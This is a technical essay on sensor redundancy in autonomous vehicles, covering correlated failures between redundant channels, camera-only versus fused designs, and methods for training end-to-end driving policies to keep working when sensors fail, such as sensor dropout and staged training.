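| Brake if either of two channels reports an obstacle | e² | about 2f |
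| Brake only if both channels report it | about 2e | f² |
| Brake if two of three channels report it | about 3e² | about 3f² |

Only the three-channel vote improves on a single channel in both columns, which is the main argument for adding a third channel. Fear of false alarms led the designers of Uber's software in Tempe to add a one-second delay before emergency braking.

These formulas all describe channels. A camera, a lidar and a radar that feed one end-to-end policy have no voter, so an engineer cannot calculate the policy's failure rate by putting the three sensors' failure rates into 3e² − 2e³.

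### How often separate designs fail together

The best-known measurement of shared failures comes from software, where several teams write the same program and the system chooses the output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985; journal article 1986) tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The programs were individually reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level.

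The failure rates appear in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which the pair wrote about five years later. A single version failed on average 700 times in a million, and groups of three that voted failed about 40 times in a million. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed at most about 1.5 times in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, not the factor of more than 400 predicted by the simple formula. If one shared cause accounted for all the failures beyond the independent prediction, it would make up between 5% and 6% of each program's failures. The 5% in the calculation above is therefore reasonable for careful work by separate people, but sensors may not behave like student programs.

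Supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that stricter development would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a group led by NASA had run the same test on 20 programs from four universities, written with a method much like the critics' own, and had also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. They also observed that many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and sometimes sat in different parts of the programs, so programs could fail on the same input without containing the same mistake. In driving, a camera network and a lidar network could likewise miss the same half-hidden pedestrian for different reasons.

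In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against an expected 115. Most of these shared failures came from one geometry mistake, in which many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language did not remove this mistake. Voting still cut average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. One very poor program caused more than half of the failures behind the 387 average, and the other 47 programs averaged about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program.

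The closest evidence for neural networks that process road images comes from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which tested several object detectors on images from the CARLA driving simulator and counted how often detectors were wrong about the same object. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong in 15.6% of cases, compared with 7.1% for FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures. Each pair had an average individual error rate of around 20%, so if their errors were independent, both detectors would be wrong in about 4% of cases. Using different architectures therefore removed most, but not all, of the shared errors above that 4%.

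Nagao and Machida also tested larger groups. Five different detectors that shared one camera were all wrong in 4.4% of cases, while one detector that received images from five cameras, mounted within 60 centimetres of the centre, was wrong on all five in 9.7%. Using different detectors helped more than using different camera positions, though they scored every camera against the objects visible in the central view, which puts the other cameras at a disadvantage. Adding detectors did not always improve voting. On a standard accuracy score, the best single detector reached 0.588. Keeping only what at least half of four detectors reported raised this to 0.609, but adding a fifth, the weakest of the set, lowered it to 0.559. The test used small detectors and one simulated town, so these figures are weak evidence of how a production car would perform.

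Language models show the same tendency on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one benchmark, where chance would give 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity. Shared errors can severely limit what voting gains. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

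A camera network and a radar network should share fewer errors than language models do, because language models learn from overlapping text while cameras and radars produce quite different data. Two driving policies trained by RL in the same simulator are more like the language models, because they share the designers' reward and the simulator's omissions. If no road ever floods in the simulator, every policy trained in it will be equally unprepared for a flood, whichever sensors it uses.

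### Cameras alone

Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and switched it off in older cars by software update. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio.

Removing a second sensor is defensible if it is much worse than the first. Suppose the camera software reports a phantom obstacle once in 1,000 hours and the radar does so once in 10 hours. Over 1,000 hours, a car that brakes for either would make about 101 false stops instead of one, and braking hard for no reason on a motorway risks a rear-end crash. Engineers could make the car ignore the radar unless the camera also detects the obstacle, but then the car would no longer brake for obstacles that only the radar detects, which was the reason for having a radar.

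The argument for removing radar depends on the quality of the radar and of the software that uses it. Extra data can harm a real policy, although an ideal one would learn to ignore data that didn't help. Newer imaging radars give a far more detailed picture than the simple units Tesla removed, so a judgement from 2021 may not hold for them.

Musk also argues that humans drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. Roads are designed for drivers who rely on sight, with painted lanes and coloured lights that neither lidar nor radar detects well. Mobileye's camera-only test cars, described below, also support the claim that cameras are enough for ordinary driving. But human drivers crash, and the comparison sets a human standard for a machine that could have better senses. It also leaves out that good drivers notice when fog or glare stops them from seeing,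 and slow down. US regulators are investigating Tesla's ability to do this, and upgraded the investigation in March 2026.

Cost is the third part of the case. Ferreira and Fallahi assign hardware cost weights of 1 to a camera, 2.5 to a radar and 6 to a lidar. These weights are assumptions, not prices, but a large difference in cost matters to a company that sells millions of cars to private buyers. If the company can fit a safety feature to many more cars by using cheaper sensors, the total benefit could be larger even if each car is somewhat less capable.

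Cameras alone cannot protect against a cause that affects all cameras. In fog, nearly every failure is shared, so β is close to 1 and voting gives almost no benefit. In cars that still have a human supervisor, the driver is the backup but also relies on visible light.

### Camera, lidar and radar together

Waymo fuses all three modalities, which its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes as redundant and complementary. Waymo also uses detailed maps as an input when visibility is poor.

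Fusion can detect things that voting would miss. Suppose a pedestrian at night gives each of three sensors a faint signal, four times as likely if someone is there as if nobody is. If the car brakes only when the evidence reaches 20 to 1, three separate channels would all vote "clear". A fused system multiplies the evidence to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and brakes. The multiplication assumes that the three signals err independently, so correlated errors are still a problem, but fusion uses weak evidence that voting discards. An end-to-end policy with several sensors learns to fuse their signals by default.

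Weast, who favours separate channels, objects that a system designed to rely on all three sensors probably cannot interpret the road once mud covers one of them. He was writing for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. Whether he is right about a particular car depends on how its developers trained the fused network.

Waymo's record of more than 200 million driverless miles is the best evidence that any of these strategies works at scale. That record reflects the whole system, including its maps, training and operating limits, so it does not isolate the contribution of the lidar or the radar. It therefore cannot prove Waymo's conclusion that a camera-only car would have done worse on the same roads.

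### Two channels that can each drive alone

Mobileye tries to keep data from different sensors separate for longer. In its True Redundancy design, one channel uses only cameras and the other uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings, including every road user and obstacle. *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which cameras and radar or lidar each sense certain elements and contribute them to one model.

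Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) explains that the company ran two fleets of test cars, one with cameras alone and one with radar and lidar alone, to prove that each channel could do the whole job. In the finished car, the camera channel is primary and the radar-lidar channel is the backup. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. He says such a car can continue safely after losing one channel, while a car that fuses all its sensor data would have to stop driving immediately. The design also lets engineers validate each channel separately on far less data, provided that the channels fail independently.

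Weast puts the human rate of injury crashes at one in 50,000 hours of driving and sets a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. Proving that a single channel meets this target would take far too much driving. He calculates that if two channels fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or once in 100 million hours, which is ten times better than the target.

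If 5% of each channel's failures come from causes common to both, most of this gain is lost. The two channels would then fail together about once in 200,000 hours, which is four times better than a human driver but fifty times worse than Weast's target. To reach the target, the channels could share no more than about one failure in a thousand, and Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared more than fifty times that proportion.

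Mobileye's 2017 paper claims that the two channels are close to independent, though not fully. It accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that they cause different errors in each. That is plausible, and having radar in the second channel helps further. But both channels are still at their worst at the same time in fog, and the earlier fog example showed a large penalty even when errors within the fog were independent. Only measurements of joint failures in bad weather could settle how close to independent the channels are. Mobileye announced in May 2026 that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for driverless operation, but that certification is not a measurement of joint failures.

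Some gaps remain even if the two channels are largely independent. The second channel cannot read traffic lights, so it needs another source of information at junctions, perhaps a map or a radio signal. Two channels also cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. The cautious rule is to brake if either reports an obstacle, which roughly doubles false alarms. Weast accepts this because a needless stop is uncomfortable but should not cause a crash if the drivers behind keep their distance. However, drivers often follow too closely.

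The design is also expensive. The ID. Buzz AD carries 13 cameras, nine lidars and five imaging radars, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. The design also relies on comparing two models of the scene, which a pair of pure end-to-end policies would not produce.

### Testing a sensor set on paper

Ferreira and Fallahi's November 2026 study gives engineers a way to find out which parts a level 4 vehicle can do without. Such vehicles drive themselves within their operational design domain and cannot count on a human to take over. The study models an imaginary car with 18 parts: eight sensors, two computers, two networks, two power supplies, and four actuators for steering and braking. It tests the car in six urban conditions, including night, rain and fog, against faults that range from a lost sensor to a failed power supply.

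Each sensor gets a score between 0 and 1 for every capability. For measuring another vehicle's relative speed, a camera scores 0.40, a lidar 0.55 and a radar 1.00. The model multiplies the score by a factor for the weather and another for any fault. In fog, that leaves 0.18 for the camera, 0.33 for the lidar and 0.90 for the radar. Overlapping sensors combine according to the rule

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

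where each q is one sensor's adjusted score. One working sensor of each type gives 0.95 in fog, and losing the radar cuts this to 0.45. Ferreira and Fallahi stress that the rule is a convenient way to represent diminishing returns and not a probability calculation, so engineers have to add common causes separately.

The car passes if it keeps a required share of its original capability after each fault. For perception, the requirement is 70% to continue the trip and 50% to stop safely. The model applies this test to the whole car and separately to its front, rear, left and right, because a working radar at the back can't replace a failed one at the front.

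With all eight sensors and a rule to keep driving after most faults, the car passed every whole-vehicle test but failed six of the directional tests. The largest shortfall was in front, where the car could no longer measure relative speed well enough after its radars failed in urban fog. A count of working sensors would not have revealed this shortfall, which is dangerous because a car in fog depends heavily on knowing how fast it is closing on whatever is ahead.

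The design passed without new hardware once the car responded to a failure of its cameras, lidars or radars by stopping safely instead of continuing to drive. Ferreira and Fallahi also removed sensors from the design one at a time, which caused 292 additional directional failures under the original policy. When all five kinds of sensing fault, including misalignment and dirt, led to a stop, the number fell to 73. Even then, the rear camera was the only sensor the car could lose permanently and still pass, and it could not pass with any pair of parts removed.

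The 75% drop is partly a result of the model's assumptions. Ferreira and Fallahi chose all the scores and thresholds, and lowering the requirement from 70% to 50% was bound to reduce the number of failures. The size of the effect on a real car is unknown. Their model also leaves out the costs to an operator of stopping more often, such as interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles. The direction of the result is still sound, because a car that has to do less after a fault needs fewer spare sensors.

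The scores are an upper limit for an end-to-end policy because they count all the information the remaining sensors deliver. A policy that never drove without radar in training may use only a fraction of that information.

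## Training a policy to keep working when a sensor fails

When a sensor fails, an end-to-end policy can make full use of the remaining ones only if it learned to do so in training, and training with all the sensors at once does little to teach this.

### How joint training neglects the harder sensor

The simplest demonstration is a toy problem from Mobileye's chief executive and its chief technology officer. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, ask a network to work out a value y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability (obstacle or clear road, say), from three sensors:

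radar: x₁ = y × r₁

lidar: x₂ = y × r₂

camera: x₃ = y × r₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each r represents a sensor's error. It is −1 with a small probability e, independently of the others, and +1 otherwise. The network also receives x₄ and x₅, which are coin flips with values +1 or −1. Radar and lidar are easy to use because the network only has to copy one number. The camera is hard to use because x₃ on its own matches y half the time. The network has to learn to multiply x₃, x₄ and x₅, which cancels the coin flips and leaves y × r₃. This product is exactly as reliable as the radar and lidar readings.

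If engineers train a separate network for each of three sensors and take a majority vote, the probability of error is about 3e², where e is the error probability of each network, as for any three independent channels. When e = 0.001, this is 3 in a million.

A single network that trains on all five numbers quickly learns to copy radar and lidar. When these two agree, the camera adds almost nothing, because both are wrong together on only about one example in a million. They disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), or on about 0.2% of examples. A network that cannot read the camera has to guess on those examples and is wrong half the time, so its overall error is e, or 1,000 in a million. It can learn to do better only from that 0.2% of the data. According to the theorem on the slides, joint training stays near an error of e for about T/e steps, where T is the time needed to learn the camera alone.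 If learning the camera alone takes a day, joint training takes about 1,000 days.

Such a network is as accurate as a good single sensor, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. But if radar and lidar fail together, it is left with a working camera that it never learned to use.

The slides give no proof of the theorem, and Mobileye does not appear to have published one. The company also uses the theorem to promote its own product, which keeps the sensors separate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have been making this kind of case for a decade. Their 2016 paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, described cases where end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training a chain of meaningful modules.

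The nearest published proof comes from outside the industry. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network trained on data where the correct label depends on the product of two inputs, while a third input matches the label most of the time. The network learns the simple third input first, exponentially fast. Even with enough data to learn the product in isolation, it ends up almost always following the simple input, both where that input is right and where it is wrong. The proof requires the simple input's error rate to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed error rate, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the product. This evidence fits Mobileye's claim of a long delay, but the set-up has one shortcut and one perfect signal instead of three equally fallible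 sensors.

Both results come from supervised learning, so extending them to RL is an inference. The argument is that reward, like a label, gives a policy no extra incentive to use the camera while radar and lidar agree. Reward is also a noisier signal than a label, which could lengthen the delay. But an RL policy generates its own data, so it might encounter disagreement between radar and lidar more often than it would in recorded data.

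### The same effect in real networks

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) compared seven object detectors that combine cameras and lidar. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more real objects with fewer false ones. With both sensors, the seven scored between 66.8 and 70.9. Without cameras, they still scored at least 56. Without lidar, none scored above 0.1. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same test data, so the images contained useful information that the combined detectors could not use.

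Shortcut learning may not explain all of this collapse. Some designs use lidar to decide where image features belong in 3D space, so they cannot place those features without it. When Zhang and colleagues forced their own network to use only a branch of this kind, it also scored zero without lidar.

Fang and Choromanska (2020) report in *Multi-modal Experts Network for Autonomous Driving* that networks trained to imitate driving also overfit to the simplest and most informative input. Studying image features more generally, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that which features a network uses depends on how easily it can extract them as well as on how well they predict the label.

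A network can also neglect lidar in favor of the camera. TransFuser, a driving network trained by imitation, copes better with corrupted lidar than with corrupted camera images. It has to learn to use images to respond to traffic lights, but it could still neglect the camera for tasks that are easier with lidar, such as detecting a stopped van.

### Sensor dropout

The most direct remedy is to take sensors away during training. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, a 2017 paper, proposed Sensor Dropout for navigation policies that learn by RL. For a car with a camera and a lidar, the procedure could look like this:

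```
for each practice drive:
    draw u at random between 0 and 1
    if u < 0.25:         lost = lidar
    else if u < 0.50:    lost = camera
    else:                lost = nothing
    choose a random moment t_fail in the drive

    at every step t:
        read the camera, the lidar and the car's own speed
        if t >= t_fail: overwrite the lost sensor's data with zeros
        let the policy choose an action
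        let the simulator move the car and return the reward

    adjust the policy to raise its total reward
```

Zhang and colleagues used the same 25% rates for their detector. The random moment of failure is an addition for driving, so that the policy practises continuing without a sensor halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre, a position from which a separately trained backup would rarely start.

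A realistic sensor failure rate would be far too low for training. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analysed a simple network that learns from data where common situations have several acceptable answers. They found that the number of steps needed to learn a rare case grows with 1/p², where p is the share of examples that contain it. If lidar failures rise from 1 in 10,000 examples to 1 in 4, the number of steps falls by a factor of about six million. That factor is not a literal estimate for a real driving policy, but it shows why engineers blank sensors in training thousands of times more often than they expect them to fail.

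Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of different rates on their detector, always leaving both sensors on for half of the examples:

| Examples without lidar | Examples without camera | Score with both sensors | Score without lidar | Score without camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
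| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

Training without lidar 10% of the time added 17 points, and raising the share beyond 25% added nothing more. Training only for lidar loss made the detector perform much worse when it lost its cameras. Engineers therefore need to train for every failure they care about, and the number of possible failures grows quickly on a car with a dozen cameras.

The loss in normal performance depends heavily on the network. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same dropout to an ordinary fusion detector, its score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Its score rose 12.1 points without lidar but fell 12.1 without cameras, so dropout alone did more harm than good. CMT, a larger detector that its developers trained with the same proportions, scored 69.7 with both sensors, 37.8 without lidar and 61.0 without cameras.

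Random dropout also did badly on a real two-armed robot. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained the robot by imitation on six tasks. With normal vision it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts. When each planned chunk of movement had a 10% chance of being computed without vision, it succeeded in only 2. Thirty attempts is a small sample, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Conventional dropout, which picks a sensor at random, made the robot fail many tasks even when it could see. Shikada and colleagues instead estimated which sensor the network was relying on most, dropped that one, and penalised the network for concentrating on a single sensor. The robot trained this way succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts under vision loss.

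When RL training uses sensor dropout, the reward may be wrong for a car whose camera has failed. Under the CaRL reward, a route is worth up to 100 points, and a car that runs a red light loses 1 point and ends its drive. Suppose the camera fails with 50 points of route left, and the policy reaches a traffic light that is red half the time. Stopping for good earns nothing more, while driving on earns 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 1, or 24.5 points on average, if no further lights follow. Training would therefore teach the policy to drive on without knowing whether the light is red. Designers who use sensor dropout probably need to change the reward after a failure so that it rewards a safe stop instead of finishing the route.

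Training with zeroed inputs also covers only the cleanest kind of failure. A muddy camera keeps sending images, and a policy trained with blacked-out images may not cope with muddy ones. Software can sometimes solve this by blanking the bad sensor, which gives the policy an input it has trained on. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) combines dropout with this idea in RL. Its agent predicts what each sensor should report, treats large surprises as a sign of failure, and shuts off the sensors responsible.

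### Training the fallback branch first

Mobileye's toy problem suggests another remedy, which is to teach the network the hard sensor before the easy one is available. Zhang and colleagues did this with Grace-BEV, a set of additions to existing detectors. They trained it in three phases:

1. Start from a detector that already works with cameras alone, and train this branch for one more pass through the data without lidar.
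2. Freeze the camera and lidar branches. Train only the parts that combine them, for three passes, with sensor dropout.
3. Unfreeze everything and train for three more passes, with dropout and a learning rate 100 times lower, so that the camera branch changes very little.

The finished detector scored 68.3 with both sensors, 32.8 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras. The camera-only detector it was built from scored about the same (32.6) as it did without lidar, so adding lidar had not weakened its ability to work from cameras alone. With both sensors, it scored 1.4 points higher than the original fusion detector and took only 0.05 milliseconds longer to process each frame. The main drawbacks are a longer training procedure and the need to start with a good camera-only detector.

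Training all the same parts together from the start gave a score of 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar. This result probably overstates the benefit of staging, and therefore the support for Mobileye's argument. A plain fusion detector reaches 66.9 with ordinary joint training, which suggests that the jointly trained version here had not finished learning. The version that had all three phases but built its camera branch from scratch is a closer comparison. It scored 64.2 with both sensors and 17.6 without lidar. Much of the ability to work without lidar therefore came from the earlier camera-only training.

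A preserved camera branch helps only while the cameras work. In the heaviest simulated snow, which degraded both sensors, the plain detector scored 0.5 and Grace-BEV scored 2.5.

Staging is harder to combine with RL. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* points out that an RL policy gathers its own training data, so a policy that trains with the camera alone encounters different situations from one that trains with lidar. For example, a camera-only policy that drives slowly would learn little about how images look at motorway speed. Developers can avoid part of this problem by pretraining only the image-processing layers on recorded data and using RL to learn the driving decisions.

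### Weighting sensors by their reliability

A network with two good branches still needs a way to weight their features. Fixed weights would mix a failed sensor's features into every decision, so many recent designs compute the weights from the current data.

Grace-BEV computes one number α for each moment from the lidar features, and combines two versions of the camera's view:

camera view = α × A + (1 − α) × B

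A uses lidar to place image features in space, and B does not. The average α fell from 0.81 with a healthy lidar to 0.49 with no lidar, a smaller drop than one might expect. The network compensates in later layers, and it scored slightly better with the learned α than when Zhang and colleagues forced α to zero. But they point out that α is only a setting that proved useful in training, so engineers could not use it to gauge the lidar's health.

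*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) weights the camera and lidar separately in each half-metre square around the car. The network estimates a variance σ² for each sensor's features in each square and gives more weight to the sensor with the smaller variance. If the camera's variance is 4 and the lidar's is 1, and nothing else favours either sensor, the camera gets a fifth of the weight. The network also learns to align the two sensors' features. When Narayanan and colleagues turned the cameras by one degree and moved them 10 centimetres, the benchmark's overall detection score fell by 3.2 points with this correction and by 5.3 points without it.

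Narayanan and colleagues trained the MambaFusion detector while blanking sensors with a probability of 0.15. It kept 87.9% of its overall detection score without cameras and 79.7% without lidar. The overall score combines mean average precision with how accurately the detector estimates an object's position, size, direction and speed. MambaFusion kept 85.2% of its mean average precision without cameras but only 67.3% without lidar, so the overall score understates how much losing lidar hurt detection. With all sensors working, its performance was among the best on the benchmark. The experiment did not include a version trained without blanking, so it does not show how much of the retained performance came from blanking and how much from the weights.

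Grace-BEV and MambaFusion are perception modules, and a good detection score does not necessarily mean safe driving, because missing a parked car two streets away counts the same as missing one in the lane ahead. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a complete driving policy, focusing on faults that damage only part of a sensor's view, such as mud on one corner of a lens.

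Their software damages training data in thirteen ways, eight for the camera and five for the lidar, and records how badly it damaged each pixel as a number M from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict a variance V for each pixel that follows this record:

log V(damaged) = log V(clean) + αM

Here α is a fixed constant, usually 3, so a destroyed pixel should get about 20 times the variance of a clean one. The network then multiplies the features at each location by exp(−ηV), where η is learned. If η is 0.1 and a clean location has a variance of 1, the network keeps 90% of the signal from clean locations and 13% from destroyed ones. A second weight sets each of the two sensors' overall share, which never falls below 15% because even a badly degraded camera may still show a traffic light.

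Tao and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the CARLA simulator's autopilot, without RL. They tested it on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres each, using a driving score in which 100 is a complete drive with no infractions:

| Corrupted sensor | Fixed equal weights | TransFuser | Weights based on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

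The gains over TransFuser exceed the spread between runs, which was 5 to 7 points, but a score of about 40 is still too low for a car on public roads. The main comparison has no runs with healthy sensors, so any loss of performance in normal driving is unclear. The test faults were also of the same thirteen types as the training faults, although with new random settings and sometimes greater severity. The weights responded unevenly to these types. A shift in the camera's colours barely changed the estimated variance, and a total camera blackout shifted weight away from the camera much less than a total lidar blackout shifted it away from the lidar.

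The closest work on a driving policy trained by RL is *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Uddin, Raza and colleagues, 2026). The policy gives more weight to road users that are near and perceived with confidence, and it is rewarded for staying in situations that the car can observe well. Removing the confidence weights raised collisions from 0.006 to 0.008 per kilometre. The tests covered night rain, fog and unfamiliar towns but not missing sensors, so they provide only indirect evidence about sensor failure.

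### Copying a teacher that has full information

Blanking sensors further weakens RL's learning signal, because the policy often lacks the information needed to link a crash to its cause. Developers can avoid this by adapting DriveZero's teacher-student method. The student drives while software randomly corrupts or blanks its sensor data, and training moves its action at each step towards the one the teacher would have taken.

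The teacher's sensors never fail, so the student has a correct action to copy at every step, even when its own camera is blank. The student also trains on the states its own mistakes lead to, which reduces the compounding errors of ordinary behaviour cloning.

However, the teacher in this method acts on information the student lacks, and sensor loss makes this known weakness worse. If the student's camera and lidar both fail while the road is empty, the teacher continues at 50 km/h, and the student learns to do the same while blind. Across many such failures, the teacher sometimes drives on and sometimes brakes, so the student learns a compromise that may be neither safe nor useful. Giving the teacher the same gaps in its view as the student, or finishing the student's training with RL, should reduce the problem.

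Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, used a planning algorithm as the teacher and no RL. Their network, FLYNN-LiDAR, has the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. It steers a simulated robot past 20 obstacles with two cameras as eyes and a 32-ray lidar, whose signals enter through the neurons for the fly's head bristles. The team tested it and three other networks on the same 500 arrangements of obstacles. The success rates with lidar on were:

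| Network | Both eyes | Left eye off | Right eye off | Both eyes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYNN-LiDAR | 96.6% | 73.4% | 91.6% | 64.6% |
| MobileNet | 86.6% | 85.4% | 62.6% | 56.6% |
| EfficientNet | 85.2% | 59.2% | 66.0% | 44.6% |
| SmallWorld (random wiring) | 88.8% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 53.0% |

Lidar raised FLYNN-LiDAR's success from 45.2% to 64.6% when both cameras were off. More surprisingly, FLYNN-LiDAR did 18 points worse without its left camera than without its right, and MobileNet did 23 points worse without its right than without its left, even though the two cameras are mirror images and should be equally good spares. The fly's wiring has slightly fewer visual neurons on the left, so losing the left camera should have hurt FLYNN-LiDAR less, not more. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each network only once, so the preference might change sides with a different random start. Engineers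 therefore can't infer from testing a car without its left camera how it will drive without its right one.

The study also makes the case for sensor dropout less clear. FLYNN-LiDAR did best with both eyes off, although it and SmallWorld were trained without dropout, while MobileNet and EfficientNet were trained with it. The networks differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to dropout. An extra sensor can also reduce performance. When the arena had unfamiliar photographic textures, switching the lidar on cut SmallWorld's success rate from 26.8% to 7.4%, although the lidar readings were accurate.

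### Remembering what the sensor last reported

Many faults are brief, such as a few seconds of glare or a loose cable. A policy with memory can keep working by using information from before the interruption. FLYNN-LiDAR, whose internal state persists from one step to the next, succeeded in 89.6% of runs when both eyes went dark for two seconds out of every four, compared with 64.6% when they stayed dark throughout.

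*From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested memory in a team of simulated RL agents that use images and sound. Its world model keeps a running estimate of the situation while data are missing and corrects it when they return. Zeroing one agent's sound at half of all steps reduced the team's success rate from 91.4% to 85.2%. The success rate of a version that concatenated the inputs fell to 30.9%. The two versions combine their inputs differently, so memory may not explain the whole difference. *MEMBOT* (2025) separates memory from the policy more clearly. It first trains a shared memory on recorded data with missing observations, then trains a policy for each task on top of it.

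Memory adds computation but has few other drawbacks in normal conditions, and it often improves ordinary driving too. However, a remembered scene soon goes out of date. A car at 14 metres per second travels 28 metres in two seconds, and its memory won't include a pedestrian who steps out during that time. The policy can use a remembered scene for a few seconds to brake to a stop, but it is dangerous for it to treat the scene as current and keep driving.

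### Walking robots that fall back on touch

Legged robots provide the best evidence that a single learned policy can have a fallback. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich used most of the methods above to train a controller for a four-legged robot named ANYmal. They trained a teacher policy by RL with exact terrain data, then a student policy with memory and a learned gate that controlled how much it used its map of the ground ahead. During training, they corrupted this map with errors like those caused by snow, tall grass and drifting sensors. When the map was wrong, the student relied on proprioception, the sensing of its own joints and foot contacts. The robot completed an Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people.

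Later robots show the same behaviour under a more severe fault. In *KiVi* (2025), a robot with its camera fully covered kept walking with a cautious, stable gait, much like that of a policy that never had a camera. The network processes vision and proprioception in separate parts. With a version that mixed them, the robot sometimes pitched abruptly when vision was bad. As in Grace-BEV, the separation seems to matter because it prevents corrupted images from disturbing the features that the fallback needs.

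Researchers disagree about how the change to blind walking should happen. *CAP* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes several systems that switch between a seeing policy and a blind one. One of these, RENet, switches when its error in reconstructing the camera's input is too large. *CAP* argues that an abrupt switch wastes the usable data in a partly corrupted depth image, and instead cleans up the image's features and gradually blends seeing and blind walking. Blending uses more of the data, but a switch is easier to test because the robot is always in one of two known modes.

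The problem is not solved even for walking. *PROOF* (2026), which develops another fallback for unfamiliar visual input, still describes visual degradation as a cause of catastrophic failure. A robot walking by feel alone can climb a step after stumbling on it, but it cannot anticipate a gap or a hurdle.

These robots show that an end-to-end policy can fall back on its remaining sensors. They succeed because proprioception provides nearly all the information needed to walk on moderate ground, and because the robot can safely learn about a step by hitting it. A car senses its own wheels and motion just as well, but those measurements contain no information about a van 40 metres ahead, and a collision is too late to find out. The equivalent for a car would be a policy that loses its camera and uses lidar and radar to slow down and stop, a smaller task that those sensors can support. The policy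 would still be a single channel, so a software or computer fault could disable the fallback too.

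## Detecting degraded sensing and unfamiliar situations

A policy may have learned to slow down and stop with only lidar and radar, but that skill doesn't help if the policy keeps receiving images from a muddy camera and nothing marks them as unreliable. Degradation detection identifies when sensing has become too poor to rely on. The system might respond by blanking the bad sensor's data, slowing the car, starting a backup controller or alerting a human driver. These responses are useful only if the alarm comes while the car still has room to brake.

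### Self-tests and comparisons between sensors

The simplest checks run inside the sensor. A camera's electronics can monitor voltage and temperature and confirm that frames arrive on schedule, and a lidar can check the power of its laser. These tests catch a dead or disconnected sensor almost at once and seldom raise false alarms. But they test only the equipment, so they find many of the faults that ISO 26262 covers but miss most of the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, such as fog and glare. They also miss some equipment faults. For example, a test that only counts frames will not detect a camera that keeps sending the same one.

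Comparing different types of sensors catches some problems that self-tests miss, because when the camera and lidar obstacle lists conflict, at least one must be wrong. Software can also track how often the two agree. If the camera module normally confirms 95% of the obstacles that lidar reports but has confirmed only half over the last ten seconds, the camera's view has probably deteriorated.

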